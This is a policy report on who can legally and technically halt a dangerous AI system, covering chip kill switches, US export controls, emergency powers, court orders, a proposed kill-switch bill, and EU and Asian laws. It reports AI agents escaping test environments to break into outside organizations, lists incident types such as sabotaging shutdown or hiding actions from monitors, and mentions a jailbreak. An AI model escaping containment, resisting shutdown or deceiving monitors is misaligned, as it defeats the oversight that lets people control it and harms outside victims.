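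Nvidia opposes kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that they would create a single point of failure for hackers and hostile governments to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned the plan. Reber did not object to features such as those for finding a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls them. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds seems inconsistent with that emphasis on owner control, since those customers will no longer be able to decline the tracking software.

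Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question, but its security argument is sound. The damage from a stolen signing key would depend on the design. If chips obey kill commands, a thief with the key could shut down chips around the world. If chips need licenses to run, the thief could issue new ones and keep chips running through a halt. The thief could not use the key to cancel licenses already in force, but an attack that kept the issuer's servers offline until those licenses expired would also stop the chips.

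A stolen private key would be especially hard to deal with in Petrie's design, because the manufacturer builds the matching public key permanently into the chip and the issuer could not replace it in chips already sold. Requiring signatures from several independent issuers would help, since a thief would need several keys. Engineers have not yet built such a system for AI chips, and Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative.

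Foreign buyers have a different fear, that the rightful holder of the switch will use it against them. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. The Decoder reported that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors. The regulator published no evidence of one, and the lawmakers' proposals alone had been enough to make the chips suspect. A year later, Beijing also denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

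Ansari expects many importing countries, not only China, to reject a system that lets one government disable their computers remotely, and considers this a greater obstacle than the engineering. International nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work with the consent of the countries they inspect and cannot shut down a reactor from abroad.

Several governments could share the switch, but the voting rule would then determine how easily anyone could order a halt. Suppose five governments hold keys. If all five must sign each renewal, any one of them can halt the chips by refusing. If three signatures are enough, three governments must refuse to halt them. If chips run by default and all five must approve a command to disable them, any one government can block the halt, including one whose own developer is under investigation.

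## Who can be compelled under United States law

In the United States, an official needs a statute or a court order to compel a company to stop an AI system, and Congress has never passed a statute for halting dangerous AI. For the June 2026 order, the government used export control law, which Congress wrote to keep weapons, sensitive goods and technical secrets from foreign buyers. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

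### The legal basis of the June order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone exports certain goods, software or technology. Normally the department publishes a rule that lists what it controls. It can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on that company at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it publishes a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic instead covered everyone in the world except US citizens and permanent residents.

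For the first few days, lawyers had to guess at the letter's legal basis. Just Security pointed to the department's powers over weapons of mass destruction, while Rozenshtein expected the government to rely on a rule about releasing technology to foreigners. Bloomberg settled the question by publishing the letter on June 16, although in October Perez still described it as unpublished. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions.

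One regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers exports for military intelligence purposes in a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. It accounts for the letter's warning about foreign military intelligence, but not for requiring a license to serve a programmer in Canada. The letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

The other is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of the 2018 act that authorizes "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. It suits an interim halt much better because it has no list of countries and its examples of interim controls include informing a person that a license is required. But it applies to technology that several departments have identified through a joint process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had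 not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

The department could act three days after the models' release, without that review, a public consultation or a hearing. The 2018 act also exempts export control decisions from the usual federal law on judicial review, so a company can challenge a letter only on narrower grounds, mainly that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A willful violation while a challenge is pending can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

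### Whether using a model is an export

The order also relied on the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Showing a Chinese engineer in California the blueprints of a controlled machine can require the same license as mailing them to China. The June order rested on the assumption that letting such an engineer send prompts to Fable was also a release.

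The rule applies most easily to a model's weights, since they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have affected only foreign employees with access to them. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government could argue instead that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. But most of Fable's answers had nothing to do with attacks. Rozenshtein thinks that to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to claim that Anthropic's safeguards could not filter out the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether they could. The letter also restricted the models themselves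 and did not mention individual answers.

The government could also argue that access to a model gradually gives away the technology, because of distillation. A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing the weights, by sending it enormous numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

Harvard Law Review finds little support for that view in the existing rules. In 2016 the department explained that a release must reveal the technology, and that potential access or a brief look at an item may not be enough. A customer who prompts Fable sees the answer but not the weights or source code. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers execute, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with much work. If that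 possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make model access a release.

The House seemed to accept the objection that remote use is not an export when it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would be unnecessary if remote use already counted as one. The department did not concede the point. In a June 26 letter quoted by Axios, it wrote that listed organizations no longer needed a license for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of Mythos 5, as if each customer received the model itself.

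The objection seems stronger on the wording of the regulations. It matters most for foreigners inside the United States, because their inclusion caused Americans to lose access, and to justify it the government needed a court to accept that answering a prompt counts as releasing the model.

One customer that lost access, Legion LegalTech, is an American legal software company with developers in Canada. It sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little to vacate. The argument may therefore remain untested until the department sends another such letter.

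An interim halt can succeed on a doubtful legal theory if the company obeys before a court rules, as Anthropic did. If Anthropic had refused, the department could have sent similar letters to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Even without letters, those companies would have risked violating a separate export rule by continuing to host the models. That rule forbids anyone to service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. But it, too, would apply only if access to a model counts as an export.

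However a court ruled on that question, export law could not stop Americans from using a model in the United States or a developer from training one. A developer that checked its users' citizenship could obey an identical letter and leave the model running for more than 300 million Americans, so the letter would not help if the danger were an agent that had escaped its operator's control.

### Emergency economic, defense and communications powers

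The government has other powers that Congress created for other purposes. Each could reach some of the companies that an authority might need.

| Legal basis | Whom it could bind | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Anyone under US jurisdiction, including cloud companies and banks | Same day, if an existing emergency declaration fits |
| Defense Production Act | Companies that supply chips, computing power or other resources | Probably days |
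| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Network carriers, and perhaps a data center's network equipment | Same day, after a presidential proclamation |
| All Writs Act | Outsiders whose help a court needs to carry out an order | Hours if they cooperate, weeks if they object |
| Federal Rule 65 | The defendant and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey | Hours for a temporary order |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most US sanctions. Once the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already extend to certain cloud services. If a foreign company were running a dangerous agent on rented American servers, sanctions could force the cloud provider to cut the company off the same day.

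The 1977 act is a poor basis for halting an American developer's model, because the government would first have to find a foreign interest in the model. The act also bars the President from restricting "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Executive Order 13873, one of the existing emergency declarations, concerns foreign information technology, but Harvard Law Review notes that it covers technology coming into the United States, not leaving it.

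The exception for informational materials helped defeat one attempt to halt a popular service. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the 1977 act to forbid American companies to distribute TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, or host its data. On September 27, hours before app stores had to stop new downloads, a federal judge in Washington blocked that part of the order. A judge in Pennsylvania blocked the hosting ban in October, almost two weeks before it was due to begin. The government had announced its deadlines weeks ahead, which gave the app's owner and users time to sue. An order that took effect at once would be in force until a court could hold its first hearing.

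The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. Under Commerce Department regulations implementing the act, an allocation directive can require a company to stop producing an item or using certain resources. In principle, a directive could make a cloud company take 10,000 chips away from one customer. The act also protects companies from damages claims when they obey, which would reassure a data-center operator worried about breaching its contracts.

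But the government uses allocation to deal with shortages of things it needs for national defense, and a dangerous model is not a shortage. Officials could claim to need those particular chips, but a judge might reject the claim as a pretext, and the developer could move its model to other chips. Congress must also renew most of the act's powers periodically. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the military's terms, which is much closer to the act's purpose than stopping a company from supplying anyone.

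Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a power to disconnect a building from the internet. Congress extended it to wire communications in early 1942. If the President proclaims a state or threat of war, the government can close facilities for wire communication or take them over, and must compensate the owners. In theory, the government could use this power to bind all of a data center's carriers on the same day, without having to persuade each one.

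A malfunctioning agent that belongs to an American company would hardly count as a war, though. An attack by a foreign state's agents might, but the computers running them would probably be abroad. Closing a carrier's equipment could also disconnect all its other customers in the building. The section's threshold for radio is lower, since a national emergency is enough, but using the radio power would do little more than cut off the tenant's wireless links. No president has used either power against the internet, so carriers would have no precedent to follow.

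### What a court can order

A court can halt an activity without a declaration of emergency, but only if someone brings a case alleging a breach of law. No federal law forbids a company from possessing or running a dangerous model, so the plaintiff would have to rely on what the model had done, such as breaking into computers, or on a general duty that the company had neglected.

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. The order lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it by up to 14 more. A longer halt requires a preliminary injunction, for which the judge hears both sides and considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, what harm each side would suffer, and what the public interest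 requires. These rules suit an interim halt because a judge can act within hours and the order lapses unless the evidence holds up.

The Justice Department used this procedure in April 2011 against Coreflood, a network of infected computers that stole banking passwords. A federal judge in Connecticut let the government replace the servers that controlled the network and send infected computers in the United States a command to stop the program. In less than two weeks, the number of requests from those computers fell from almost 800,000 a day to fewer than 100,000. The operators were plainly breaking fraud and wiretapping laws and did not appear in court to object. A leading AI developer would send lawyers, who might well argue that the company had broken no law.

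If the developer lost and still refused to comply, the court might try to enforce its order against the developer's cloud provider. An injunction binds the defendant, its employees and its agents, as well as others who have received notice of it and are "in active concert or participation" with them. Courts have disagreed about when an internet company meets that description. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that an injunction ordering users to remove defamatory posts did not bind the website that left the posts online, because merely doing nothing was not helping those users. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a federal judge in New York held that an order against a pirate music site did bind Cloudflare, which knew about the order and helped visitors reach the site.

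A cloud provider that knowingly keeps running the forbidden model for the developer is in much the same position as Cloudflare. One that only stores a copy of the weights is closer to the website in Chicago. A provider with its own license to sell the model could argue that it is acting for itself and not with the developer, and an electricity company that supplies the whole building would have an even stronger case. The plaintiff could avoid the question by naming the provider as a defendant from the start, but would then need a legal claim against the provider too.

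The All Writs Act of 1789 also lets a judge make an outsider help carry out an existing order or warrant. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialed. The company was closely connected to the matter, the burden on it was small, and the FBI could not do the job alone. All three are likely to be true of a cloud provider ordered to suspend an account identified by number. But the act gives courts no power to start a case of their own, so the government would still need a lawful order against someone before a judge could require others to help.

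An outsider that contests an order can also use up the time a halt is meant to save. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped its request six weeks later, after finding another way into the phone. Suspending an account takes far less work than writing new software, so a provider would have a weaker objection than Apple's. But a six-week delay would have lasted longer than the entire June halt.

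On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, a state-law claim against conduct that endangers the community, and asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits. OpenAI responded that every major laboratory faces the same problem and pointed to the safeguards and independent reports that followed the attack.

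A plaintiff can use public nuisance law without a statute about AI. But the suit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and it is mainly about how the company should develop models in the future. A plaintiff who wanted to stop a particular model immediately would have to ask for a temporary order and persuade the judge that the next few days mattered.

### What existing AI laws leave out

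No existing AI-specific law in the United States gives an official the power to stop a running model. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in June, recognizes the risks of advanced models and agents, but Perez finds that it does not specify who may order a deployment to stop. Its firmest provision directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such prosecutions may deter other attackers, but they happen only after the damage is done.

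California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of large models to publish safety frameworks, submit risk assessments and report critical safety incidents, according to DLA Piper (2026). Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both states can seek fines from a company that breaks these rules, but a developer could report an incident on time while keeping the model running.

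Reports can still help an authority decide whether to seek a halt, but an official who learns of an incident after 15 days has missed the period when an interim halt would have been most useful.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Rep. Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would create the missing power. The sponsor's text, dated July 13, gives that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

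The bill covers companies that operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and offer it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A company is exempt if it offers the system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use. The Secretary would update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

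The bill values the computing power at the market price of cloud computing, so the amount of computation needed to reach the $100 million threshold changes with that price. At $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys 50 million hours. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, that is about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or seven times the EU threshold. If the price fell to $1, a developer could do twice as much computation before the bill applied. Falling prices would therefore exempt increasingly capable models unless the Secretary adjusted the definition.

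Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to carry out every type of stop the bill lists, from suspending a single account to shutting down the whole system. The Secretary would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These abilities could allow a narrower halt than the one in June. The list does not mention stopping a training run.

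The Secretary could order a halt only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. U.S. House of Representatives drafters defined four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
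- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The definition of loss of control is broad enough to cover some minor misbehavior, such as an agent changing a safety setting without permission. But in every case the incident must already have happened, so the bill as written would not let the Secretary halt a system that was only suspected of being dangerous. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident in describing the milder measures that companies might have to prepare, but not in describing the Secretary's power to issue an order.

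The bill would probably not have authorized the June order. Amazon's researchers had shown that people could misuse Fable, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or caused a disaster.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not intended, but OpenAI could argue that they were part of a test. The government could answer that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents left the test environment and entered another company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which helps the government, but it does not define "other structured testing". The bill would be clearer if it covered any test whose effects reach outsiders.

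As soon as practicable after receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry (the automatic record of the system's operation), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had obeyed. The Secretary would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The June order had no comparable check. Preserving the weights protects evidence but also leaves the company with a working copy of the model.

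The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but its petition would not suspend the order. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal, so the company would have an answer by the seventh day at the latest. It could also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Judges can usually suspend an order while they consider a case, but the bill sets them no deadline.

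The bill also sets no time limit for the halt. A temporary restraining order expires after 14 days unless a judge extends it, but an order under this bill could continue until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down. The Secretary would not have to specify what the company must fix, so a developer could face the same uncertainty that prolonged Anthropic's negotiations in June, though it would know which incident had led to the order.

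Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the technology. A developer earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might decide to pay. The stronger threat is an injunction, which the Attorney General could seek in federal court if the Secretary referred the matter. A company that defied the injunction could be held in contempt.

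The bill does not generally bind the companies that could carry out a halt if the developer refused. Chip makers, electricity suppliers and cloud companies that only rent out machines fall outside it because they do not offer the model to anyone. A cloud company that sells a covered model as a hosted service might fall under the definition if it earned enough from those sales, and Amazon, which sells Claude, is an obvious candidate. But the bill would not require that company to switch off machines running a customer's own model.

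Congress has regulated hosts directly before. In 2024, after the earlier attempt against TikTok had failed in court, it barred app stores and hosting companies from serving the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law. TikTok went offline in the United States on the night of January 18, 2025, and returned the next day after the incoming president promised that companies would face no penalties. The statute made the hosts' obligations clear, but the law's effect still depended on the government's willingness to enforce it.

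H.R. 9917 has not become law. If both houses do not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and a member would have to introduce it again. Newer bills are also competing for attention. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a revised FRONTIER Act or the new SAFE AI Act might have a chance, but considers the prospects for any federal law within a few months grim.

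### California's proposed shutdown power

California may act sooner. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI system in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says companies would also have to develop shutdown protocols and have them verified. Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

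The shutdown power would apply when a developer refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The developer would have the first chance to act, and the state would not have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But a rule that depends on refusal needs a deadline, or a company could keep negotiating while the system ran. The recommendations would also shorten the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers of large systems to show that they can shut those systems down.

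OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, so the state could order either company to act even if its servers were elsewhere. The order would also take the model away from people in every other state, and the developer might argue that the Constitution leaves regulation on that scale to Congress. Congress could also override the state's law. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal "floor" for AI legislation, which suggests that states could still impose stricter rules.

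For now the proposal is only a set of recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Hashim and colleagues think a bill could pass early in 2027. An ordinary California statute passed then would not take effect until January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house approved it as an urgent measure, which would give the state the power immediately.

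## Who can be compelled in the European Union, Asia and the United Kingdom

Unlike the United States, the European Union has an AI law that lets officials take a model off the market. The power covers general-purpose AI models, which are broadly capable and can be built into many systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission enforces them through its AI Office.

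### Withdrawing a model from the EU market

Article 93 of the AI Act contains the power to halt, which applies to a model's provider, normally the company that developed the model and markets it under its own name. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

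Article 93 calls this a request. Perez explains that the Commission can choose whether to make it, but that a provider which then fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Unlike the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States, the AI Act does not add a penalty for each further day of refusal, but the Commission considers how long a breach lasted when it sets the fine.

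Christoph describes the Commission's powers as a sequence in which the AI Office can demand documents, then examine the model, including its source code, and then request measures. It does not have to complete every step before ordering a withdrawal. Before it can require a provider to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such condition for a withdrawal, the most drastic measure, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Commission would still have to show a court that a milder measure would not be enough.

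The AI Office may also negotiate with a provider first. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic made similar promises to the US government to end the June halt, but no comparable procedure made those promises binding.

A withdrawal from the EU market is easier to carry out than the June order was, because it depends on where customers are and not on their nationality. A provider can use billing addresses and internet addresses to block most European users and leave everyone else connected. For example, after Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on March 30, 2023, to stop processing Italians' personal data, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. Less than two weeks later, the authority published its conditions for lifting the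 order, so OpenAI knew what it had to fix, and the service returned on April 28. The order was an interim halt on an AI service, though it was based on privacy law and not on dangerous capabilities.

### Urgent interim measures

Fines are too slow to enforce an interim halt on their own. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which is longer than the entire June halt in the United States. The draft rules would have allowed 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

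The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the final version of those rules, gives the Commission a faster power. Before opening formal proceedings against a provider, the Commission can order urgent measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. The regulation kept this clause on interim measures from the draft. The Commission adopted the regulation on July 20, and it entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

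The Commission must establish a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight, before the provider has had a full chance to rebut it.

The prima facie standard suits an interim halt because it does not require final proof. But the Commission needs some evidence that the provider broke a rule, and a company can produce a dangerous model without breaking any rules. If the Commission had received Amazon's report on Fable after these rules took effect, the jailbreak would have been evidence of danger. To order an interim measure, the Commission would also have needed to identify a duty that Anthropic had probably neglected, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The US Commerce Department did not have to accuse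 Anthropic of breaking any rule.

The regulation sets no time limit for an interim measure and does not require the Commission to specify how the provider can end it. EU competition law, which uses the same prima facie standard, requires interim measures to last for a specified period. The new clause mentions only the time before proceedings open, so it is unclear whether the Commission could use it afterwards.

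A provider could also dispute the legal basis for an interim measure. The AI Act does not mention such measures against general-purpose models. The Commission created the power in a regulation that was supposed to set out procedures, and a court might decide that the Commission exceeded its authority. The regulation does not set a specific fine for disobeying an interim measure either. The Commission could probably avoid both problems by making a formal Article 93 request at the same time, since the Act expressly punishes a refusal to comply with one.

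It is hard to predict how quickly the Commission would act. It has had a similar power in competition cases for decades but has rarely used it. In October 2019 it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to suspend certain contract terms, 16 weeks after opening the case. This was its first such order in 18 years. A dangerous model would be more urgent than a contract dispute, but the AI Office has fewer people with experience of such cases. Christoph describes the office's unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a report that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

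A court challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission order. The provider would have to ask the president of the EU's General Court to suspend it and show that waiting for the full judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm.

### What the EU powers cannot reach

Article 93 binds only the provider. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it but cannot use Article 93 to make a cloud company stop the servers, an electricity supplier cut the power, or a chip designer withhold a license. A provider based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact, but that representative is unlikely to control any of the servers.

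The power also covers only the EU market, so a provider could withdraw a model from European customers and keep running it for Americans, including on servers in Ireland or Finland. An AI agent operating from the United States could still break into a European hospital's computer systems.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. Providers must build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. But Perez points out that no public authority can order anybody to press the button. A national regulator can require corrective action, including a recall, which may mean disabling a system already in use. It can give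 the company up to 15 working days to act, and can impose provisional measures only if the company does not do enough in that time. Christoph reported in May that pending amendments would postpone the duties for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027.

Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, also promise to restrict or withdraw a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. Each developer decides whether its own risks are acceptable, so the code is least useful when the developer and the regulator disagree.

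### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon have to find out whether its powers cover AI labs' internal tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test in July. Separately, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing last summer and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

On August 24, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office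 had asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office has spent months gathering evidence about incidents that were already over, so it has had no urgent reason to order a halt. The investigations would therefore test how far the law reaches, but not how fast the Commission can act.

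According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the main legal question is whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Several parts of the Act favor the companies. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Another clause exempts research and testing before a model's release. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Lawyers argued in October that these exemptions put laboratory testing beyond the Commission's reach.

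The Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to people familiar with its thinking whom Stanciuc cites. It could also argue that the duty to assess systemic risks would be much less useful if it began only at release, because developers make many of the decisions that determine those risks before then. The companies can reply that the Act's drafters chose release as the starting point, and that the Commission cannot change this by calling a test a risk assessment.

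The exemption for testing also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition fits a driverless car on a public road much better than an accidental escape. Agents that break into another company's servers are acting in the real world, but OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the test environment.

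A stronger argument for the Commission may be that the companies used the models for more than research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reads the exemption in Article 2(6) as arguably covering only models that a company trains and uses internally solely for research. On that reading, a laboratory whose staff also used an unreleased model to write software for its commercial products could lose the exemption. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. However, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* accepts that research and development before release alone do not trigger the Act. The outcome may depend on facts that only the companies have, such as how else their staff used the models.

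If the companies win this argument, the Commission will lose both the chance to fine them and the power to order an interim halt to a laboratory test that is going wrong. Such an order requires a prima facie finding of an infringement, which the Commission cannot make where the Act imposes no duty. If the Commission wins, it could try to halt such a test, because the regulation lists keeping a model off the market as only one example of an interim measure. It would still need to learn of the problem in time, and Perez notes that EU deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, depending on the type of incident.

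### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea, Vietnam and China have also given officials the power to halt AI systems or services. Perez collects the provisions, which differ most in how much has to go wrong before an official can act.

| Law | Trigger | Who gives the order | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency | Developers, users and service providers, unless they have good cause to refuse |
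| Korea, Framework Act on AI | An investigation finds a breach of the act | The Minister of Science and ICT | AI developers and companies that offer AI services |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | A serious incident | The competent state agency | Developers and providers |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 35 | The authority finds a risk of serious harm | The state authority for AI | Operators of systems that predate the law |
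| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | A provider refuses to correct a breach, or the circumstances are serious | The relevant regulators | The service provider |
| China, human-like AI measures of 2026 | The same | Regulators, chiefly for cybersecurity | Providers of services such as companion chatbots |

Korea's older law comes closest to an interim halt. An official can request an "emergency shutdown" before anybody is hurt and without showing that the company broke a rule. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law does not require anyone to build a shutdown function. The Minister of Science and ICT can only recommend one, so a company might receive a valid request and have no quick way to comply. The law also lets every central agency make requests without putting any of them in charge, and Perez doubts that this could work in a real emergency.

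The newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, defines who is in charge more clearly but works more slowly, because the minister must investigate and find a breach before ordering a company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces an administrative fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which would matter little to a large developer.

Vietnam's law took effect on March 1, 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system without waiting for an order, and notify the authorities. A state agency can also require a suspension, even if the company has already acted. Perez considers this the most complete national division of responsibility for stopping an AI system.

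The Vietnamese law gives systems that were already running when it took effect 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the authority can have them suspended if they pose a risk of serious harm, without waiting for an incident. The government can therefore act earlier against an old system than a new one, which is backwards if the newest systems are the most capable.

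China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators normally issue warnings and set a deadline for corrections before suspending a service, but they can skip these steps when the circumstances are serious. The 2026 measures, which took effect on July 15, also require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop its service and keep the relevant records. A provider that has to be told to stop can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if people's health or lives have suffered.

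These Chinese powers apply to services for the public, so they do little to stop a training run or an agent in a private test. But they can be enforced through others besides the provider. App stores must reject or remove apps that break the 2026 rules, and the internet regulator can have other Chinese bodies use technical means to block a generative AI service that a foreign company offers in mainland China. China's general Cybersecurity Law also lets the government restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security emergency, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet.

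### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers but cannot order a halt. An official who wanted to halt a system would have to rely on older laws, some of which apply to the companies that the EU's AI Act leaves out.

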